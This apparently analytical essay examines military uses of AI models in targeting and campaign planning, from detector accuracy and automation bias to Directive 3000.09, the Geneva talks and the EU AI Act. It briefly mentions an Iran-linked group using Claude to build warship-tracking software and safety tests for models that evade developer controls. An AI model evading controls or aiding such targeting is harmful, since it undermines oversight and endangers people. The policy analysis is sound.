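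A language error can put people on a target list even when no image is wrong. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that the Israeli army had used language models to translate intercepted Arabic, and that one translation turned something like "payment" into "payload", which put people on a target list. Somebody caught the error. If nobody had, a perfect detector would have made matters worse by finding those people more reliably. The NZ Herald also reports an internal audit in which some Israeli systems for processing Arabic failed to interpret key slang.

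**Commanding drones.** Khlaaf writes that Anthropic has submitted proposals for autonomous drone swarming. A proposal is weaker evidence than a test or a deployment, and a swarm does not necessarily need a language model. In the collection by Hendrix and colleagues, Lauren Kahn writes that the American LUCAS, an attack drone first used in the war with Iran, has some swarming ability, but she does not mention a language model.

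A system that took spoken orders would probably divide the work among several programs. Suppose an officer says, "Search the ridge, stay away from the village, and report any vehicles." Speech software transcribes the order, and a language model turns it into map boundaries, heights and a list of things to look for. Ordinary autopilots fly the drones, and a small detector on each one looks for vehicles. The language model can stay at headquarters, so it doesn't need to fit on a drone or keep working when the enemy jams the radio.

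Simple software could reject some of the model's mistakes, such as a route into forbidden airspace, but it would not detect that the model had marked the wrong village if both villages were inside the permitted area. The officer would probably catch this error if shown the boundaries on a map before take-off and if they looked at it. Testing the detector alone would not reveal the error, because the detector could identify every vehicle correctly while searching the wrong village.

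**Writing software.** The clearest recent case involves targeting software rather than a weapon's guidance system. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had disrupted an Iran-linked group that used Claude to help build a program for tracking American warships. The program used public information, including ship and aircraft radio identifiers and searches for commercial satellite images, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The group also had Claude research weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and control systems.

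This supports the warning in *Mind the Gap* that enemies would use commercial models for surveillance and targeting. It is also another sign that access to data matters more than what the model retains from training. A ship's position from last year is useless for an attack today, so the group needed a program that could collect new positions.

Once a model has written a program, the program can run without the model. If the program is a conventional detector, testers can examine it as they would any other. A fault is harder to find if the same model also wrote the tests, because the model may have made the same wrong assumption in both.

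General-purpose models can also affect a detector by generating its training images. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a proposal to use images from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to help Pentagon computers "see" the battlefield. If the launchers in those images all had the wrong number of wheels, the detector might learn to look for the wrong vehicle. Testing it on real photographs labelled by people would expose the mistake, but testing it on more generated images would not.

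### Do general-purpose models see well enough?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), published by Google researchers in November, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

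The 73% is the share of the models' mistakes that were visual, not the share of visual questions they got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of all the questions correctly on a single try. About 58% of the questions included an image, and visual mistakes can occur only on those, so the models' error rate on questions with images was at least about twice their rate on the others.

The researchers also chose the questions partly because at least one model had got them wrong, so the test is good for finding weaknesses but a poor guide to how often models fail on ordinary pictures. The test was harder for people than its title suggests. Four people tried the original version of each question, and their individual answers were right 91% of the time, below the best models' scores on the whole test. That comparison is rough because the people didn't attempt the three variants of each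 question.

The consistency results are more relevant to a weapon. Kelly and colleagues tested whether a model could answer four closely related questions correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row. The five best models succeeded on an average of 86% of the groups of questions. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, they would have succeeded on only 61%. Their mistakes must therefore cluster on certain questions, so asking the same model again may produce the same mistake.

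*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people can answer easily, also shows consistent weaknesses in current models. But its everyday photographs are very different from radar images or satellite images of camouflaged tanks.

General-purpose models do better in comparisons with specialised detectors. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (2026) tested models from several companies on difficult road scenes, including rain, snow and dense fog. Google's Gemini 3 beat two specialised detectors, YOLOv5 and RT-DETRv4, on a precision-based measure and a recall-based one. It fell just short of RT-DETRv4 on a stricter measure that also requires the boxes around objects to fit closely.

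The stricter measure compares the model's box with the correct one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Suppose a lorry fills a box 10 pixels long and 4 wide, and the model draws a box of the right size 2 pixels too far forward. The boxes share 32 pixels and cover 48 in total, so the score is 0.67, which passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails one of 0.75. The error hardly matters when an analyst is counting lorries in a depot, but it could matter when aiming a small weapon at one of them.

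These results count against Khlaaf's statement that general commercial models are much less accurate than purpose-built military ones, but they don't refute it, because neither detector in the comparison was military and satellites don't see vehicles from the side. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) explains that a system that has learned to recognise cars partly by their wheels may have trouble when it looks straight down on a roof. The study tests five detectors that look for whatever object a user names. All five learned from ground-level photographs and had no extra training on aerial pictures. One contains a language model, but all five are detectors rather than chatbots, so the study doesn't establish how well a model like Gemini reads satellite images.

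An army could settle this for its own purposes by giving the same satellite images to a general-purpose model and to a detector trained on labelled aerial pictures. It should count both the vehicles each one misses and its false alarms per square kilometre. The labels also have to be as detailed as the job requires. Pierson notes that an intelligence analyst may need to know only that an object is a tank, whereas someone choosing a target may need to distinguish a T-72 from a T-90.

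A larger, general-purpose model could be useful even if it were less accurate than the detector at finding launchers. In the earlier example, a detector raised 585 alerts for 100 launchers. The larger model could examine just those alerts and give reasons why some might be false. But both models would use the same images, so this would be a weaker check than a second sensor.

### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

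In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

According to Schuler's account of the CNN report, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's cargo manifest. The system reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and gave a wrong answer about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the original intelligence and stopped the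 operation.

Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, writes that the chatbot "misidentified" the materials on board. The fuller account mentions no pictures of the cargo, so although the word might suggest that image recognition failed, more labelled photographs of ships would not have prevented the error. Linking each statement in the report to the manifest entry or intercepted message behind it might have prevented it, because a reviewer could then have seen how little evidence supported the conclusion.

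When targets are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones in text analysis too. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear parts, and a model that reads manifests always flags that ship but also flags one innocent ship in every 1,000. For every 10,000 ships, it will flag about 11, of which ten are innocent. The analyst may have had another reason to suspect this ship, which would make the warning more likely to be correct, but a warning this serious still needed better evidence than one answer from a chatbot.

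CNN relied on four people familiar with the episode and could not establish what the ship was really carrying. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a judgement about what would have followed a boarding. It is less speculative that a language model helped bring armed forces close to boarding a ship, although it did not choose a target in an image or control a weapon. A definition of military AI limited to autonomous weapons would exclude this system.

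### AI as electricity

Some scholars would object to the whole distinction for another reason. Horowitz and colleagues call AI a "general-purpose enabling technology" rather than a weapon in itself. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) borrows the example of electricity from a paper by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe. Warships with electricity ran faster, communicated better and were harder for an enemy to detect, and none of these advantages came from electric weapons. AI might similarly change war mainly by improving repairs, factories, software and planning, in which case a study of AI weapons alone would miss most of its effect.

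This is a good reason to define military AI broadly, but it doesn't mean that evidence about one use applies to all the others. Several systems can, however, fail together if they depend on the same model or data centre. When the Pentagon removed Claude, for instance, everything that used it needed a replacement, whatever its purpose. Horowitz and colleagues themselves report a recommendation by Paul Scharre, another contributor to the collection, that researchers should study specific applications of AI.

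Hickey, who works at OpenAI, is more concerned with how states judge each other. A foundation model that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence with little modification, so a rival government may not be able to tell which use the model's owner intends. The rival could then prepare for a threat that does not exist or overlook one that does. This problem applies much less to a narrow detector trained to find missile launchers, because its military purpose is obvious.

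### Trusting software too much

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a computer's recommendation without checking it properly. Horowitz and colleagues describe operators who hand judgement over to software without realising it has flaws, and who then miss its false alarms and omissions. Because the cause is mainly human, the bias can affect the use of a detector, a language model or an old program with fixed rules.

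Khlaaf concludes that the line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is "superficial" in practice. She adds that if Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they must also be too unreliable for decision support. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 human-rights groups, calls the separation between recommending a strike and carrying it out "dangerously thin", according to Slashdot's *Iran War Provides a Large-Scale Test For AI-Assisted Warfare*.

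That follows only if the person in between adds nothing. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials prevented a boarding by going back to the original intelligence. Somebody also caught the Arabic translation error. A ship can take days to cross a sea, which leaves time for such checks, but an officer with a few seconds to approve each target may not have time for them. These two cases can't show that human review usually works, because mistakes are easiest to notice when a reviewer catches them, and one that nobody catches may never become known as an AI error.

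Better software can make human review worse. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and a careful reviewer catches half of the errors, so ten get through. A new version makes only ten errors, but the reviewer has learned to trust it and now catches only one. Nine errors still get through, just one fewer than before, even though the software's error rate has halved.

Analysts can also trust automation too little. Pierson says that American imagery analysts tend to treat it as merely advisory and check its results by hand, even where models outperform people working alone. They are personally responsible for judgements that may lead to military action, and their training rewards individual skill. The analyst who used a chatbot on the ship's manifest worked in the same military, which suggests that habits and rules vary a good deal between offices. Schuler reports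 that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking AI-generated information. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Anthony King, who argues in his book on AI and war that much of the literature ignores how military organisations use the technology.

Armies could measure over-trust by secretly inserting known errors into exercises and counting how many the reviewers catch. The errors should include both false detections and invented or mistranslated statements, since an officer who is good at spotting one kind might be bad at spotting the other. Exercises could also vary how much time reviewers have and whether they see the original evidence. Polished reports may deserve special attention, because in the Chinese ship case the familiar report format apparently made a chatbot's answer look like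 ordinary intelligence.

Learning from real operations requires better records. One of the American airstrikes in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official had said that AI helped with targeting in those strikes, but a military spokesperson later told Airwars and The Independent that there was "no way of knowing" whether it had helped with a particular strike. The NZ Herald describes a similar gap in Israel, where a former senior officer said that reports to senior leaders did not show whether people or AI had produced the intelligence. Khlaaf told PBS that recording whether a recommendation came from AI would be trivial to engineer. Investigators would also need the record to include which model or detector produced the recommendation and what evidence the reviewer saw.

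## Which systems the arms-control and safety rules cover

The rules that apply to the software determine whether anyone has to keep the records Khlaaf recommends. Most of the detailed rules for armed forces cover weapons that attack without further human approval, and most rules for general-purpose models cover civilian products. A language model that helps a headquarters plan a war is neither such a weapon nor a civilian product, yet people often discuss both sets of rules as though they covered all military AI.

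### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they use machine learning. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the armed forces can use them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent. Congress has since passed a law on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the review, nor do supervised guns that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles.

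The Department of Defense directive does not apply to mines, unarmed vehicles, "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" or systems that are not weapon systems. The cyber exclusion matters more now than it did in 2023, when no model could have taken over a well-protected network by itself. A military AI agent that did so today would be subject to other Pentagon rules on cyber operations, but it would not need the directive's review.

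The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, but this exclusion is hard to apply to targeting software. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services and people they need to work. A program in a drone's control station that ranks targets for that drone might therefore count as part of the weapon system. The directive also lists "cuing potential targets to operators" among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. The same program looks more like intelligence software if it runs on a headquarters server and produces a list for every aircraft in the region. In either place, the program would not need the senior review as long as a person selected the targets.

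Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and much of it explains how the department can approve weapons that attack without further human action. A commander might meet the requirement by choosing the area, the time and the type of target.

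The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, required the directive to be updated by 3 September, but the latest version known to be public still dates from January 2023. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rapid revision might cut testing short or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Just Security calls for the update to tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "operator-supervised systems" and "agentic warfare".

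The presidential memorandum is much broader than the directive. It requires national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available "without delay", and to adopt only AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also rescinds the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance that went with it. That guidance banned some uses of AI and required extra checks for other, high-impact uses, and it could apply to language models as well as narrower software. A replacement policy was due within 90 days, along with a classified annex. If the important limits are in the annex, outsiders will not be able to tell whether planning models have their own rules.

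### Attempts to extend the directive

Both armed services committees in Congress have drafted versions of the 2027 defence bill that would extend the rules beyond autonomous weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House version would require the Pentagon to revise the directive to cover mission planning. The new guidelines would apply to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. The bill's examples include operational planning, target development and matching munitions to targets.

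Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He argued that conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many people with different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI reached its plan. He slightly overstates the checks in the older process, since several reviewers could all rely on the same outdated database, but he is right that planning software needs something to replace colleagues who object to a plan.

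The Senate draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes its main requirements. Operators must be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system must keep records of "target selection data and logic". A central repository would collect reports of failures and near misses.

The record-keeping rule would apply differently to different kinds of software. A detector can store the image, the box it drew and the score. A language model can store the documents it was given and the reasons it generated for its ranking, but researchers have found that a model's stated reasons don't always match what determined its answer. Investigators would do better to save the model's inputs and run it again with one document removed. If the ranking changed, that document probably affected the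 original result.

The Senate text would also prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed such a ban in a separate bill. A model could therefore draw up the list of cities and missile bases to attack as long as a person decided on the launch. The Pentagon's independent testing office would check whether covered systems worked in realistic conditions, although the department had asked for a two-thirds cut to that office's budget.

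These were committee drafts. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the 2027 act.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts or bans particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2017. Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the international talks have no agreed definition of such weapons. The experts' 2025 working text described them as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. Like the Pentagon's definition, this wording does not mention machine learning.

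Earlier proposed definitions varied widely. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise an influential one under which a system must expand its abilities beyond human expectations, without human intervention, to count. China suggested a similar standard in 2018. This standard is closer to some people's idea of AGI than to any drone, and a treaty that used it would have left out every weapon in service. For the same reason, Simmons-Edler and colleagues object to definitions that require "full autonomy".

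The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide what would follow the experts' work. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Løvold (2026) gives the fullest account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He favours a treaty but describes the changes to the text in enough detail for readers to judge the outcome themselves.

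Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. By Thursday evening, the draft listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday night, the draft replaced the protocol with an instrument that had binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, it still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and both were gone by 3.30.

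Under the final text, states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026), work on the instrument will continue until 2028, and the experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition.

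Løvold calls the subject of the talks "AI weapons". The term is too broad because it could include a language model that recommends targets, which the experts' definition excludes if a person orders the attack. It is also too narrow because a weapon that follows fixed rules could meet the definition without containing any AI. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, used similarly broad language after the conference when she warned about the spread of autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", while states delay a binding instrument. Much of that AI belongs to platforms such as Maven, where a person approves each target, so even the protocol that most states wanted might not have covered it.

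Shortly before the conference, Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, asked what a future instrument would mean for the challenges of "algorithmic warfare". Under the present definition, it would probably mean very little for software that only makes recommendations. No treaty on military AI was therefore under discussion, so the result was not the failure of one.

States that want binding rules could take the subject to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, so no country has a veto. They could also write a broader definition there, but fewer military powers would probably join a treaty that also covered planning software, because their headquarters already use it.

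### The wider talks on military AI

The General Assembly discusses military AI separately from autonomous weapons. Resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, affirms that international law applies to AI in the military domain throughout a system's life. It also requested views, mainly on areas other than autonomous weapons, and Acheson responded. These areas include intelligence analysis, logistics and command, so they cover frontier models used for planning. A successor, resolution 80/58, arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026.

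Holding two separate sets of talks is reasonable, because diplomats who already disagree about drones would gain little by adding logistics software to the same negotiation. The weapons talks are much further along, with draft definitions and a fight over binding rules. The talks on other military AI cover a broader subject but have a weaker process, in which diplomats are still exchanging views.

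The broadest of these texts is the United States' 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It describes AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, and says that an AI application may guide a physical system or remain "purely in the digital realm". Its examples of military AI include weapons and decision-support systems as well as payroll and recruitment software.

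This definition clearly includes language models. However, the declaration is voluntary, and its measures have to be general enough to suit both a loitering munition and an accounting program. For instance, states should make sure that military AI has "explicit, well-defined uses". The same principle appears in the Pentagon's directive, and it suits detectors better than general-purpose models. If an army defined a model's use only as "planning", testers would have almost nothing to test.

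The final version of the declaration, from November 2023, also dropped a useful limit. The version published that February said that states should keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" would have covered an AI adviser as well as an automatic launcher.

A series of conferences called REAIM, for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, has a similarly wide scope, and its documents cover planning models. The Netherlands held the first conference in The Hague in February 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" that restored the words on nuclear weapons. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. The United States and China,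 two of the countries most likely to use the best planning models, did not endorse it.

### Military exclusions in the civilian rules

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules for general-purpose models, but Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion applies to any type of organisation, including private companies that build such systems.

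Suppose a company sells one large model to hospitals, banks and an army. The army's planning system is outside the Act if it serves "exclusively" military purposes. The underlying model is also on the civilian market, so its developer still has duties under the Act, including tests for serious risks if the model is powerful enough. Those tests might reveal that the model helps with cyberattacks or evades its developer's controls, which an army would want to know. But they would not show whether it plans a river crossing well, or how it weighs civilian deaths against speed. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model trained only for armed forces, because the exclusion refers to AI "systems" and the Act regulates models in a separate chapter.

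The preamble to the Act justifies the exclusion partly on the grounds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in military activities. That is a fair reason to leave tank-hunting drones to arms-control talks, but international law has no specific rules for planning models. Although the general laws of war apply and determine which attacks are unlawful, they set no limit on how often a planning model may be wrong.

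The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, has no legal force but influences what governments worry about. Its second edition came out in February 2026. It covers general-purpose AI, so it does not assess ordinary target detectors. Its risk chapters cover subjects such as crime, cyberattacks, biological weapons, unreliable agents, loss of control and jobs. None is about armed forces using the models for targeting or planning, although the findings on reliability apply to those uses.

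Congress addressed more advanced AI in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the same act that mentions waivers for autonomous weapons. Section 1535 required the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must study how AI might develop beyond present systems, including towards AGI, and what rival countries are doing. It must also propose policies for adopting and overseeing such systems, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027.

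The provision requires a study but sets no conditions that an AGI, or any other model, must meet before officers use it. It also mainly concerns future systems, whereas the planning models already exist. Another section of the act requires the department to develop a common method of assessing the AI models it uses. That section may be more useful for present models, because nobody has to decide whether they count as AGI.

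### Three systems under the same rules

Three examples show the differences. The first is a loitering munition that searches an area, recognises tanks and attacks them without human approval. The second is a language model that reads intelligence reports and ranks 200 possible targets, and an officer then approves or rejects each one. The third is a frontier model that proposes campaign plans, including which bridges to destroy, where to send fuel and when the army should cross the river. A commander chooses between the plans.

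| Instrument | Drone that recognises tanks | Model that ranks targets | Model that plans a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Covered, with senior review | Covered only as part of a weapon system, without senior review | Not covered |
| Geneva experts' 2025 working text | Covered, but states have agreed no rules | Not covered, because a person decides to attack | Not covered |
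| General Assembly talks on military AI | Mostly left to Geneva | Covered, with no binding duties | Covered, with no binding duties |
| Political declaration and REAIM documents | Covered, voluntary | Covered, voluntary | Covered, voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Excluded | System excluded, but duties may remain for the underlying model | System excluded, but duties may remain for the underlying model |
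| *International AI Safety Report* | Not assessed | Assesses such models, but not this use | Assesses such models, but not this use |
| House draft of the 2027 defence bill | Already under the directive | Covered | Covered |

Neither set of rules places specific, binding requirements on frontier models used in military planning. Commanders are still responsible under the laws of war, and the presidential memorandum's general requirements apply to every American system. A supplier can also add conditions to its contract, as Anthropic tried to do. But no public text in force requires a government to show that a planning model works, or to get senior approval, before relying on it.

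The rules are also strictest for the system that can do the least damage in a single use. A loitering munition carries one warhead, while a campaign plan that wrongly treats a city's water pumps as a military power supply could harm many thousands of people. Stricter rules for the munition make some sense if commanders use the time they have to review plans, because they may have days to study a plan but nobody can stop the munition in its last second.

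Like the Altius drone, the target-ranking model could change category through a change in settings alone. If the headquarters set the model to send its top 20 entries straight to armed drones, the combined system would select and engage targets without further human input. Under the directive, it would then be an autonomous weapon system and would normally need senior review. If the headquarters added an officer who approved each entry within five seconds, the review would no longer be required. An army that wants to field the system quickly therefore has a reason to include a human approver, even one with no time to judge the targets.

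### Rules for AI-powered weapons

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a broad category, AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems (AI-LAWS), that would include more of this software. It covers systems that need machine learning and contribute to decisions or advice on lethal force, if the AI also creates its own risks, such as failing in unfamiliar terrain.

The tank-recognising drone and the target-ranking model would both qualify as AI-LAWS. So would the campaign planner if it recommended attacks, though probably not if it only scheduled fuel deliveries. A Phalanx gun would not, nor would the early Harpy, which the paper treats as a conventional weapon. The paper's examples of AI-LAWS include Maven and ChatBIT, a Chinese military language model.

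The paper makes five recommendations, which do not suit all these systems equally well.

1. Ban AI from making decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and ban or tightly limit its advice on nuclear strategy.
2. Set up a voluntary group of states that develops and updates common standards for testing.
3. Ban "AI generals", meaning systems that direct human soldiers.
4. Clarify when civilian models, data centres and researchers become lawful military targets.
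5. Have universities and companies declare how they will keep civilian research separate from military work.

The testing standards would be easiest to write for detectors. States could agree on how far a detector's accuracy may fall when it moves from forest to desert, and each could run the test without showing its software to the others. They would have to agree on what a good plan is before they could write standards for planning models. The fourth recommendation is mostly about general-purpose models, because a planning model may run in a data centre that also serves hospitals and schools. If the model helps an army choose what to attack, the enemy could argue that the data centre contributes to military action and is a lawful target.

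The ban on AI generals is harder to define. It would cover a model that issued orders to soldiers, whether in ordinary language or through a control system. But an officer could read out the model's orders, and the soldiers would do the same things. The ban would achieve something only if it also required the officer to have the time, information and authority to reject the orders, and that requirement would be worth applying to any planning software.

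### Rules for uses

The opposing view is that rules should depend on what a system does, whatever technology is inside it. The Pentagon's definition already works this way, and there are good reasons for this approach. A faulty weapon that destroys a family's home does the same harm whether the fault was in a hand-written rule or a learned component. Definitions based on technology also go out of date, as the division into narrow AI and AGI has. Inspectors would have trouble enforcing them, because a drone's behaviour may not reveal whether it contains a neural network. A government could also replace a small learned component with fixed rules, claim that its weapon was now conventional and avoid the tests.

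A rule about uses has to define the use carefully. CSIS proposes counting some command software as an autonomous weapon system, but it describes the rule's scope in two ways that would cover different systems. The formal definition would exclude the target-ranking model, since an officer approves every attack. In the next sentence, CSIS says that the directive would then apply to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This would cover the target-ranking model, if it counts as an agent, and perhaps even an agent that orders aircraft fuel. A rule that broad could give reviewers more logistics software than they can handle.

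Simmons-Edler and colleagues are more convincing about how to test systems than about which systems the rules should cover. Engineers can examine a short list of fixed rules line by line, but they have to test a neural network on many examples, and a language model in long tasks as well. A single test for every system that recommends targets would be useless for some of them. But using different tests doesn't require a separate legal category for AI-powered weapons. Regulators could decide whether a system needs approval based on its use, and what evidence its makers must supply based on its technology.

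The House draft comes closest to this arrangement because it covers AI that "materially influences" decisions about force, so adding a hurried officer to the process would not take a system outside the rules. But it applies only to AI, and an old database with a wrong entry can influence a decision just as much. Someone would also have to decide what counts as material. One practical test would be to give two groups of officers the same exercise, show only one group the model's recommendation, and see whether the groups choose different targets.

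### What the United States and China agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (relayed in Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent's version covers only military decisions, while the Chinese one could apply to all AI. The "SI" in the Voice of America headline, apparently short for superintelligence, suggests a third subject.

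The word "involved" is vague, and the pledge's effect depends on how it is read. If a person must approve every attack, the pledge would forbid the tank-recognising drone and the automatic mode of a ship's gun, and both countries would have to give up weapons they already own. If a person only has to launch the drone or switch on the gun, the pledge would change nothing. Under either reading, it would do little to restrict the campaign planner, because a commander who signs a plan after ten minutes is involved in the decision.

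In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi had made a much clearer pledge, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It covered only that decision, which very few people are entitled to make, and did not mention the AI that might advise them. Bessent's broader promise appeared in none of the written statements released after the Shenzhen talks, so if one country later accuses the other of breaking it, they will first have to agree on what was promised.
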